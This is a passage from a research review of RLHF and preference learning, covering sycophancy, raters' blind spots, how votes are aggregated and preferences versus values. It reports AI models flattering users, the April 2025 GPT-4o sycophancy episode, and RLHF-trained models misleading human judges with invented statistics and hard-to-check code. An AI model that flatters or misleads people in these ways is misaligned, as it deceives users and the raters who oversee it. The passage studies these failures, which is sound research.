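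They also tested whether this gap predicts the effect of optimisation by applying best-of-N selection to a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. As N grew, the model agreed more often on prompts where agreement scored higher and less often on the rest. The same reward model can therefore make a policy more sycophantic on some questions and less so on others.

This may help explain why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results with Claude 2's reward model. Reinforcement learning led to more biased feedback and made the model repeat users' mistakes more often. Best-of-N selection, which used a different starting model, reduced the repetition of mistakes and made answers depend less on the user's beliefs. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed too.

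To stop training from adding sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose an agreement penalty. The developer subtracts λ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief, where

λ = β log(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if that is negative. In the Great Wall example λ is 0.41, exactly the advantage that raters gave to agreement, and the model goes back to agreeing 30% of the time. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model, this one is closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. It should therefore preserve as much as possible of what else the model learned.

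The penalty does not affect the original 30%. It also requires detecting when a user holds a false belief and when an answer endorses it, which is hard to do reliably because people often imply their beliefs without stating them. A policy trained against a detector can also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection.

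### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, 2025. By Sunday it had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

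OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI acknowledged that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers, though the clicks are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. In an early assessment, the company thought that several changes, including others to memory and to the freshness of the data, had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI described no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the clicks contributed.

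Memory may have played a part even without any change in training. OpenAI had seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models by placing a short profile of an invented user directly before that user's question. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o mini. A profile of the wrong person made little difference.

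OpenAI's checks before the release had not stopped it. The standard tests looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small share of users who received the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose not to hold back the update on their impressions alone, because the signals from users were positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

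An A/B test is a poor safeguard against flattery. OpenAI's tests measured thumbs-up rates, choices between two answers, and how much people used the model. These measures are close to the signal the update had added to training. If people reward flattery with a click, it will raise both the training reward and the test result. The expert testers could notice the change because they were judging whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended rather than whether they enjoyed the answer. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy and let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good.

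### Approval without correctness

Raters can also approve of a wrong answer because they can't find the mistake, even when the answer has nothing to do with their own opinions. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes such mistakes harder to find. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model read a story of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. People had three minutes to judge each answer about a story and ten minutes for each program, and they earned more for correct judgments.

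For the story questions, Wen and colleagues trained one model against a general reward model built on Chatbot Arena votes and another against a reward model built on people's judgments of similar arguments. They had too few human judgments for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

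| Task and source of the reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

The share of correct answers barely changed, so the extra approval was mostly unearned. The false positive rate, which is how often people accepted wrong answers, rose by about 24 percentage points on the stories and 18 on the programs. People spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless.

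The trained models' wrong answers had fewer obvious faults. Before training, a model might argue for one option and end up defending the other, which made the mistake easy to notice. After training, one model defended a wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented economic statistics, and the person judging it cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The faulty programs also became harder to read, and some passed every test that people wrote for them.

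Faults in the training setup may explain much of this, as Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They found that the reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The policy did receive the story, but the code cut it off so early that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

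Under those conditions, a policy can't raise its reward by finding the right answer, so it can only learn to be more persuasive. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose with the reward, from 49% (about chance) to 72%.

They then put the old faults back but kept the newer model. Accuracy stayed near 50%, but it didn't fall as the reward rose, whereas in their copy of the original experiment it had. The model therefore failed to learn the task because of the missing text, and accuracy probably stopped falling because of the newer model or the added reasoning.

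Wen and colleagues said they left the information out deliberately, because real raters often can't check a long text in the time they have. That is a reasonable argument for limiting the information given to the reward model. It is less convincing for the policy, since a developer has no reason to train a model on questions it can't answer.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the study with human judges. They found milder faults in the programming experiment. Its code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but they did not test a corrected version. The original human results still show that people accept more wrong answers from a model trained in this way, but those results are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has the same effect, because a policy that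 can earn approval with correct answers has less incentive to learn to mislead.

### Annotators and users

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead. They argue that this incentive has already caused trouble in deployed products, but through user feedback rather than annotator feedback. The difference matters because developers have far more control over annotators. They can't instruct users to click thumbs-down on a comforting falsehood, but they can tell annotators to check facts, pay them for accuracy, give them reference material and remove those who do poor work.

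Users know things that annotators have to guess, such as what the user wanted and whether the advice worked. But users may also believe the mistakes in their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, because that person can reward agreement with their own belief. A separate rater who doesn't share the belief has less reason to reward agreement, but might still prefer a supportive answer out of kindness to the user.

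The datasets fit this conjecture only loosely. Visitors to Chatbot Arena judge answers to their own prompts, and they strongly preferred agreement with invalid moral claims, as Shapira and colleagues would expect. But Anthropic's annotators also judged answers to their own prompts in HH-RLHF, and their preference for agreement was small. They were doing paid work and may not have cared whether they were right, which would make agreement less appealing. A direct test would have both the people who asked the questions and independent raters judge the same answers.

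### Advice that people like and that serves them badly

A preference for flattery may be harmful if flattery affects people's judgment as well as pleasing them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

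The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either supported their behaviour or said they were at fault. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. Those who received flattering replies felt more strongly that they were in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined conflicts and 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or put things right, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively.

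Participants nevertheless preferred the flattering replies, trusted the flattering model more and were more inclined to use it again. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered two of the three experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people rated flattering replies about 9% higher in quality. Training on those ratings would favour replies that made people less willing to repair their relationships.

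Making the replies friendlier or more neutral didn't significantly change these effects, and neither did telling participants that the reply came from a person instead of an AI system. So a developer probably can't solve the problem by making a flattering model sound less warm. The experiments measured what people said they would do soon after reading a reply, not whether they later apologised. A forum's verdict can also be wrong, particularly when its members hear only one side, and sometimes a person does better not to apologise. The results are still good evidence that people's ratings of advice don't always reflect how it affects their judgment.

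Flattery can also keep people from learning what they set out to learn. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers with the help of a chatbot. Of those with an ordinary GPT chatbot, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random examples that fit it. The ordinary chatbot tended to offer examples that matched the participant's current guess, and such examples can never show that the guess is too narrow. It could do this without stating anything false, so a rater who checked each reply for errors would have found none.

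Not every study finds that people reward extra flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants' ratings of sycophantic assistants did not differ significantly from their ratings of an ordinary one. They did rate a deliberately objective assistant lower for respect, at an average of 3.66 compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic one. People may dislike bluntness more than they enjoy extra praise. If so, developers could reduce flattery somewhat without losing approval, as long as the model corrects people politely.

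### Can better conditions make raters more reliable?

The simplest remedy is to combine several raters' votes, as Sharma and colleagues suggest. This helps only where most raters are right. If five raters each have a 60% chance of choosing the correct answer, their majority will be right 68% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, the majority will be right only 32% of the time. Extra votes would therefore help with easy misconceptions but could make matters worse with the ones that fool most people.

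A better judge could greatly reduce sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to be sycophantic, generated 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions and had a judge pick the best. When Claude 2's reward model was the judge, about 75% of the chosen answers endorsed the misconception. With an ideal judge that always preferred the truth, about 25% still did, presumably because the model had not produced a single truthful answer in those cases. The reward model also chose fewer sycophantic answers when the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the conversation it read.

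The information human raters have matters as much as the care they take. Someone who judges a summary of a report they haven't read, or legal advice without the relevant law, is in the same position as the reward model that never saw the story.

Raters may also need more time. The known answers to the story questions came from people who read without a time limit. The people Wen and colleagues recruited used their full three minutes and were wrong about 41% to 43% of the time even before RLHF. This suggests that time limits cause many errors, but they did not vary the limit, so they can't say how much longer people would need. More time may not be enough for programming, where people checked the trained model's programs slightly more thoroughly and still made more mistakes.

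AI models can also help the rater. A model can write a critique that points out possible errors, generate tests for a program, or divide a long task into parts that a person can check. Two models can also debate in front of the rater. Wen and colleagues consider these methods promising, but note that most studies of them had not used subtle, misleading errors. Work on critiques by Saunders and colleagues in 2022 was an exception. An aid that helps people find ordinary bugs might not help much when a model has learned to write programs that pass people's usual tests.

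Replacing the rater with a model doesn't automatically remove the bias either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. For social harmony, Claude wrote that the judge should reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model using such instructions for 20 values, and using instructions that favoured the opposite of each value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The researchers had picked values likely to produce this effect, and when they used 20 values chosen at random, the difference had no consistent direction.

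People could also judge advice later, once they know how it turned out. A taxpayer who misses a deadline because of a clear but mistaken explanation would no longer rate that explanation highly. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but it gave no results.

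Delayed ratings should work best when people can see the consequences of advice and trace them back to it. When a program crashes, the user can see the failure and connect it to the chatbot's code. The effects of advice about a quarrel are often harder to trace. Someone who is advised not to apologise may lose a friend without learning that an apology would have helped, and may still think the chatbot was right.

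## Whose preferences are learned, and how are disagreements settled?

Careful raters can still disagree because they want different things. The preferences a reward model learns therefore depend on who the raters are and how training combines their judgments.

OpenAI chose InstructGPT's annotators with a screening test in which candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. Ouyang and colleagues looked for people whose flags and rankings matched the researchers' own about 75% of the time. They also asked which cultural groups' sensitive speech each candidate could recognise, because they could not legally hire by demographic group. Of the nineteen annotators who later answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three quarters were under 35. The customers who supplied most of the prompts weren't representative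 of the public either, since for most of the project they came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees.

Choosing annotators who agreed with the researchers doesn't seem to have made the votes artificially uniform, since a separate group who didn't take the screening test agreed with each other slightly more often. But only 1.1% of the prompts used to train the reward model asked for a moral judgment, so these agreement rates are weak evidence of how far the annotators' values differed.

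Research datasets have since drawn on larger groups. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compare their own dataset, Community Alignment, with two earlier ones:

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
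| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators in groups balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | None | 473, in the US and UK | 2,215, in five countries |

Community Alignment's annotators came from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and earned $28 to $90 an hour depending on their country and education. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, which lets researchers see real disagreement. These are research datasets, and commercial developers may use quite different annotator pools.

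### Preferences that no answer satisfies

However carefully researchers choose the voters, they can't learn from the votes about a preference that none of the answers satisfies, such as a bereaved user's wish for a reply that draws on their faith.

To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues had the polling firm YouGov recruit 15,000 people, representative of the same five countries. Each person picked one of four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts. The researchers had prepared three of the answers to differ in values, for instance one traditional, one secular and one balanced. The fourth was an ordinary answer from the model Llama 3.3. People's average choices clustered around the balanced answers, but in every country a substantial share leaned clearly in each direction.

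Language models varied much less. When 21 of them answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and only 41% of the participants had preferences within the range that the models covered. A common way to produce answers for people to choose between is to sample four from one model, but these sets included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

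The researchers then tested whether the choice of answers affects training. They had GPT-4o vote on answers to PRISM's prompts, always favouring one value, such as tradition. With PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, the fine-tuned models hardly moved towards that value. With deliberately varied answers from a single model, the fine-tuned models beat their starting versions in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. The voter was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the answers.

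The survey probably overstates how often people disagree in everyday use, because the researchers selected model-generated answers that differed in values and excluded choices of the ordinary Llama answer from their main analysis. Many real votes have little to do with values. Liu and colleagues show a PRISM pair in which a user asks who the South African president is. The winning answer names Cyril Ramaphosa, and the losing one names Jacob Zuma, who had left office years earlier.

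### Whose opinions do reward models favour?

Earlier studies gave language models opinion polls and political quizzes, and one from 2023 found that ChatGPT leaned towards environmentalist and left-libertarian views. But a model may refuse to answer such questions, or change its answer when the wording changes. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) avoided refusals by testing seven open reward models, which score each answer option. Elle converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers that 60 groups of Americans gave to 493 Pew survey questions.

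How well a reward model matched people overall depended mainly on the model. But the models tended to match the same groups best, with an average correlation of 0.67 between their rankings of the groups. They most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, and matched some religious groups and people with strong political ideologies less well.

This isn't good evidence that the votes favoured Southerners' opinions. Suppose a reward model scores both answers to a yes-or-no question equally. On Elle's scale, where 1 is a perfect match, it would score 0.95 for a group that splits 55% to 45% and 0.60 for one that splits 90% to 10%. A group with divided opinions can therefore seem well represented by a model that favours neither answer. Elle also tested only finished reward models, so the study can't separate the influence of the votes from that of the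 underlying language models.

The results on stereotypes are easier to interpret. One test item introduces an Arab man from the Middle East and offers three continuations: a statement that he is a pacifist, a statement that he is probably a terrorist, and an irrelevant remark about a dog. Across thousands of such items, two of the seven reward models tended to prefer the stereotyped continuation.

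### One score for people who disagree

Suppose five raters compare three answers. Three raters rank A over B over C, and the other two rank B over C over A. The table shows each answer's share of the votes against each rival.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A wins 60% of its votes against B and 60% against C, while B beats C every time. No set of scores can reproduce all these results, because A's two equal wins would require B and C to have equal scores. B has the highest average share of votes, and the best fit of the Bradley-Terry formula gives it the highest score, about 0.3 points above A. The fit therefore predicts that A wins only 42% of its votes against B, instead of the actual 60%. If a policy starts out giving the three answers equally often, training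 at β = 0.1 will make it give B about 95% of the time.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a reward model's scores rank answers by their average win rate, a ranking known as the Borda count, when there are unlimited votes, every pair gets the same number of votes, and the model is free to give any score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that a developer who picks a training objective also picks a voting rule, whether or not they mean to.

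B is a reasonable compromise, since everyone ranks it first or second while A is two people's last choice. C's influence is harder to defend. C is nobody's favourite, but A would have won by 60% to 40% if the developer had left C out. The winner can therefore depend on which weak answers happen to be in the data.

Votes also don't show how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. If the information is worth 10 points to the 20% who need it and −1 point to everyone else, who find it annoying, then it is worth 1.2 points per student on average. But it loses the vote by 80% to 20%, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

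Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when comparison data leave out something that affects people's choices, such as their income, no method can always use the comparisons alone to rank answers by average benefit. They don't conclude that stronger preferences should always count for more, because a system that followed the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Fairness conditions

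Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions, provides standards for judging a voting rule. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of them to RLHF:

- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher score.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if the majority's choices on all the pairs fit together into one ranking, the scores follow that ranking.

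In the example with five raters, the majority's choices form a consistent ranking of A over B over C, so a reward model that puts B first violates majority consistency. It still satisfies Pareto optimality, as the standard method always does when the reward model can give any score to any answer. But Ge and colleagues proved that the standard method can violate both conditions when the reward model is linear, meaning that it scores an answer by adding up fixed features using learned weights.

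*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains how training can produce a reward model that contradicts a unanimous preference among raters. Suppose raters care mostly about politeness and a little about detail, but most pairs in the data differ a lot in detail and hardly at all in politeness. If the size of the reward model's weights is limited, training loss is lowest when nearly all the weight is on detail, because that makes the model's correct predictions on most pairs more confident. The model may then score a slightly more detailed answer above a slightly more polite one, although every rater would choose the polite one. In practice, disagreement among raters limits the weights, because large weights produce confident predictions that some of the votes contradict.

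More flexible reward models can fail in the same way. Hollender and Kraiczy proved this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for simple neural networks of any fixed width. Better data can help. In an idealised case where the comparisons cover every kind of difference evenly, a linear reward model satisfies Pareto optimality, though it can still violate majority consistency. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) uses a different training method and reports fewer violations of both conditions than with the standard one.

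These proofs show that failures are possible, not that they are common in large reward models. Large groups of raters are also rarely unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy think Pareto optimality matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Without it, an answer could score higher than one that is both more helpful and less toxic.

### How much average benefit can votes lose?

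Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss as a ratio, which they call distortion. It is the highest average benefit that any allowed policy could give users, divided by what the trained policy gives them. They assume that each user values every answer somewhere between 0 and 1 and votes by a personal Bradley-Terry formula, in which a number *s* multiplies the gap in value. A larger *s* means more decisive voters. (The paper calls this number β, but it has nothing to do with the KL penalty.)

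For example, suppose 9% of users value answer A at 1 and all other answers at 0. The remaining 91% value A at 0 and each of the others at 0.04. At *s* = 5, the small group votes for A almost every time, while everyone else is nearly indifferent and votes against it only 55% of the time. The votes between A and any other answer split almost exactly in half. A gives about 2.5 times as much average benefit as the others, but the vote totals don't distinguish it from them.

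Gölz and colleagues proved that if each user casts only one vote, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

This is about 1.3 at *s* = 2, 2.5 at *s* = 5 and 5 at *s* = 10. The possible loss grows as voters become more decisive, because decisive voters vote the same way whether they care a little or a lot.

RLHF has a weaker guarantee. With no limit on how far the policy can move, its distortion is at most the square of that expression, or about 6.4 at *s* = 5. With a limit, distortion can grow exponentially with *s* when most of the votes compare two answers with a third that the policy hardly ever writes. The scores then reflect how each answer does against the third, while the policy mostly has to choose between the two. Gölz and colleagues don't know whether distortion can be that large when the compared answers come from the starting model itself,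 which is closer to common practice.

Nash learning, which looks for a policy that at least ties with any rival policy, achieves the best possible guarantee in every setting studied. This makes it a better choice against the worst case but doesn't show that it would do better on ordinary votes. The whole approach also assumes that one person's benefit can be added to another's on a common scale, which many philosophers and economists would question.

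### Reasons to vote dishonestly

Under a Borda count, raters can sometimes get a better result by lying. In the example with five raters, B wins even though three raters favour A. If two of those three falsely rank B last, B's average win rate falls from 70% to 50% and A wins with 60%.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proved that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences under two methods designed for raters with different preferences. With one method, a single dishonest rater can in the worst case make the policy almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In the paper's example, the rater claims a strong preference about a feature that nobody cares about, and so gains influence over the features people do care about.

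A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with *k* raters, any strategyproof method can end up with only 1/*k* of the best possible average benefit. They used a classic theorem about elections, which shows that such a method must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. That person may disagree with everyone else, or both options may be worthless.

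They get around this by adding assumptions about which policies are possible and accepting a small incentive to lie. Their method estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature, with an allowance for uncertainty. If five raters' weights on humour are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the median is 3. If the last rater claimed a weight of 100 instead, the median would still be 3, but the average would rise from 3 to 22. But the method needs enough comparisons from each rater to estimate their preferences, and half of PRISM's annotators made 19 or fewer.

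Paid annotators who judge strangers' prompts probably have little reason to go to this trouble. The risk seems greater when a company trains on feedback from users, because some of them may belong to an organised campaign and care strongly about what the model says on their subject.

### Separate models for different people

Ouyang and colleagues accept that no single system can match everyone's preferences at once. One solution they suggest is training models that can adapt to different groups. For the five raters, a developer could give A to the three who prefer it and B to the other two, so everyone would get their first choice. The college chatbot could tell low-income students about the Pell Grant without bothering anyone else. When an answer affects only the person who asked, adapting it to that person is better than any voting rule.

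The developer first has to learn what each group wants. Elle added short descriptions of the user to the prompts, such as the user's sex, but most of the reward models Elle tested matched the group in question less well with them. Training on a group's own votes is more promising. *PLURAL* (2026) provides about 18,000 rows each for India and Brazil, and describes PRISM as too small for training country-specific add-ons to a model. But Zhang and colleagues found wide differences within every country, so a national model would still average over people who disagree.

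A developer who doesn't know which groups matter can at least detect disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They used Anthropic's votes on helpfulness and harmlessness without labeling which was which. On prompts designed to defeat refusals, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. A model that used the low end of each answer's range did so 13% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness was only two percentage points lower. This caution suits requests for dangerous help, but it could also make the college chatbot leave out the Pell Grant, since that information is unpopular with most users.

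The main objection to personalisation is that satisfying a user can harm someone else. A perfectly personalised model would write a leaflet with a false polling date for a user who wanted one, and the voters it deceived would have no say in how the model behaves. Ouyang and colleagues warn that models made for particular groups may still affect the rest of society. They also suggest that annotators from a minority might be given more weight when a text disproportionately affects that minority, which is the opposite of letting each user's preferences decide.

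Even when nobody else is affected, a personalised model may harm users by flattering them, since information about a user tends to make models agree with that user inappropriately.

### Agreeing on rules first

A society could let people personalise the tone, length and religious outlook of a model's answers, and decide together on limits that apply to everyone, such as a ban on false voting information. Ouyang and colleagues point to Gabriel's proposal to look for principles that people endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs. Public deliberation is one way to look for them. Unlike a vote between two answers, it lets participants explain their reasons to each other. For example, a low-income student could tell the others why the Pell Grant matters, and some of them might change their minds.

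Deliberation has problems similar to those of relying on annotators. Someone has to choose the participants, and annotators or models still have to interpret the resulting rules when they judge particular answers. If participants still disagree after a long discussion, they have to vote, and the outcome may again depend on the voting rule and on which options the organisers put forward.

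## Can preferences stand in for values, and what is used beside them?

Human preferences might be the wrong target even if a developer recruited representative raters, gave them plenty of time and information, and combined their votes fairly. For example, a frightened woman who has watched a mole grow and darken for two months might ask an assistant to tell her it is nothing. One answer warmly tells her so. The other explains that such changes can be a sign of skin cancer and that she should see a doctor this week. She understands both answers but prefers the first that night, even though the second is better for her health.

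Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are useful evidence of what people value but should not themselves be the target of alignment. They call the view they oppose preferentism, and divide it into four theses:

- **Behaviour:** people act roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a reward function can represent.
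- **Rationality:** a rational agent maximises expected utility (the value of each outcome, weighted by its probability), and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
- **One person:** an AI system is aligned with someone if it satisfies that person's preferences as far as possible.
- **Many people:** an AI system is aligned with a group if it satisfies their combined preferences as far as possible.

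### What a choice leaves out

The Bradley-Terry formula treats raters' mistakes as random, but real mistakes follow patterns. For example, people fear losses more than they value equal gains, and they change their choices when someone rewords the options. The woman's choice of reassurance could mean that she values a calm evening above her health, or that she values her health but can't face the news tonight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that even favouring the simplest explanation of her behaviour can't rule out absurd ones, such as that she always chooses the opposite of what she wants. They would assume that people's errors come from limited time and attention, and so give more weight to choices made after longer thought.

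The deeper objection from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues is that a preference doesn't include the reasons for it. They propose modelling a choice in three steps, because people construct preferences from values such as honesty, kindness and health. The person judges the options by each value separately, weighs the values against each other where possible, and then decides. When the weighing fails, the person may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. This could happen to someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and comfort without political freedom, but a reward model would still have to score both on one scale.

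### Does a rational agent need a single scale?

The usual argument for a single scale is that others could exploit anyone without one. Suppose a patient can't rank surgery against medication. She swaps a place on the surgery list for medication, then swaps the medication for the same surgery with an extra $100 fee. Neither swap went against her preferences, but she has ended up worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a simple solution: refuse any option that is worse than one already turned down. She would then refuse the second swap, so nobody could exploit her this way, even though she still can't rank the two treatments.

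Expected utility theory also covers how to pursue a goal but not which goals are worth pursuing. Using it to design an assistant carries a further risk, because a system that maximises its total reward across many conversations has an incentive to steer users towards requests that are easy to satisfy. If frightened people give low ratings to honest medical answers, such a system could increase its reward by changing the subject. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building systems that rank outcomes within a task but have no preference about which task they are given, though they concede it is unclear how to do this at scale.

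### One person at different times

A month later, after a doctor has removed the mole, the same woman may be furious with an assistant that told her not to worry. If her preference changed only because she learned more, a developer can aim for what she would have wanted had she known it earlier. But preferences also change when people adapt to hardship or take up a new way of life, and then neither the old nor the new preferences are better informed. It might also be easier for an assistant that serves her current wants to change them than to satisfy them.

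Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that a general assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant. It would admit uncertainty about what someone wants, leave hard choices to that person, and refuse to harm others. When a request conflicts with the values behind it, the assistant would follow the values. Such an assistant could acknowledge the woman's fear and truthfully say that many changing moles are harmless, but still urge her to make the appointment.

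They think RLHF already works partly like this, whatever its developers call it. An annotator usually reports which answer is more helpful or less harmful, not which one they would want for themselves. Someone who would prefer reassurance can still vote for the honest answer if the instructions ask which is the better medical advice. On this reading, the votes are data about a standard that the instructions mostly determine.

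### Many people and one standard

The classic argument for combining preferences is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose each person and the AI system satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory and share the same beliefs about the world, and the system prefers whatever everyone prefers. Then its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

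Harsanyi argued separately that the weights should be equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the starting point, because people's preferences may be incomplete and hard to compare with other people's. Votes may also measure the wrong thing. If a developer asked users whether they would enjoy a model that could generate copyrighted short stories, most might say yes, but their votes would measure enjoyment and leave out the writers' claims. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto.

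Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that the people affected by each kind of AI system negotiate the standards it should follow. Standards for medical advice would concern patients and their families, but also doctors, who would have many needless appointments if an assistant referred every harmless freckle to them. Where people can't agree, the researchers would sometimes use the standards people *would* agree to, or let each group run its own system if that barely affects anyone else. But someone still has to judge what people would agree to, and that person has much of the power the negotiation was meant to share.

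### The case for preferences

The mole example is easier for preferentists to handle than it looks. If the woman knew how much better the outlook is when doctors catch skin cancer early, she would probably want the honest answer, so an assistant that served her informed preferences would give it.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, reply that preferences can't determine what counts as being informed. A developer who ignores choices made in fear has judged that fear is a poor guide, and that judgment doesn't come from her preferences. They are right that preferences alone are not enough. But a preferentist can accept a few such judgments and leave everything else to people's preferences, just as doctors routinely judge whether a patient is fit to consent and leave the other decisions to the patient.

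The two views also agree more often than the argument suggests. Suppose a man whose father died of an incurable inherited disease decides, calmly and with full information, that he doesn't want to know his own risk. Both his informed preferences and the standards of a good assistant would favour leaving the subject alone. The views differ if he asks the assistant to say that he is certainly not at risk, because a standard of honesty could forbid that even if he wants to hear it.

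People can also have preferences about rules. The woman may want reassurance tonight and still think assistants should always warn people about dangerous symptoms. A developer could collect votes on such rules from people who are not frightened at the time, although voters may not foresee how a rule will work in a particular case.

Finally, anyone who replaces votes with principles has to write the principles. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that one powerful system built to serve humanity's combined preferences would probably lead to a "tyranny of creator values", but a company that writes rules for hundreds of millions of users is open to the same charge. They would answer that the people affected must agree to the rules, but asking people whether they agree is another way of collecting preferences. The two sides still differ over whether a well-informed vote settles the matter, as preferentists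 hold, or can be outweighed by good reasons, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold.

Votes also reflect imposed values. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that annotators label the data, but project managers and clients often decide which values take priority.

### How researchers treat the question

Most technical work doesn't address this debate. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values. Of the 94 papers, 82% used preferences in place of values, and 9% were based on principles. In 91%, the researchers didn't specify whose values they meant.

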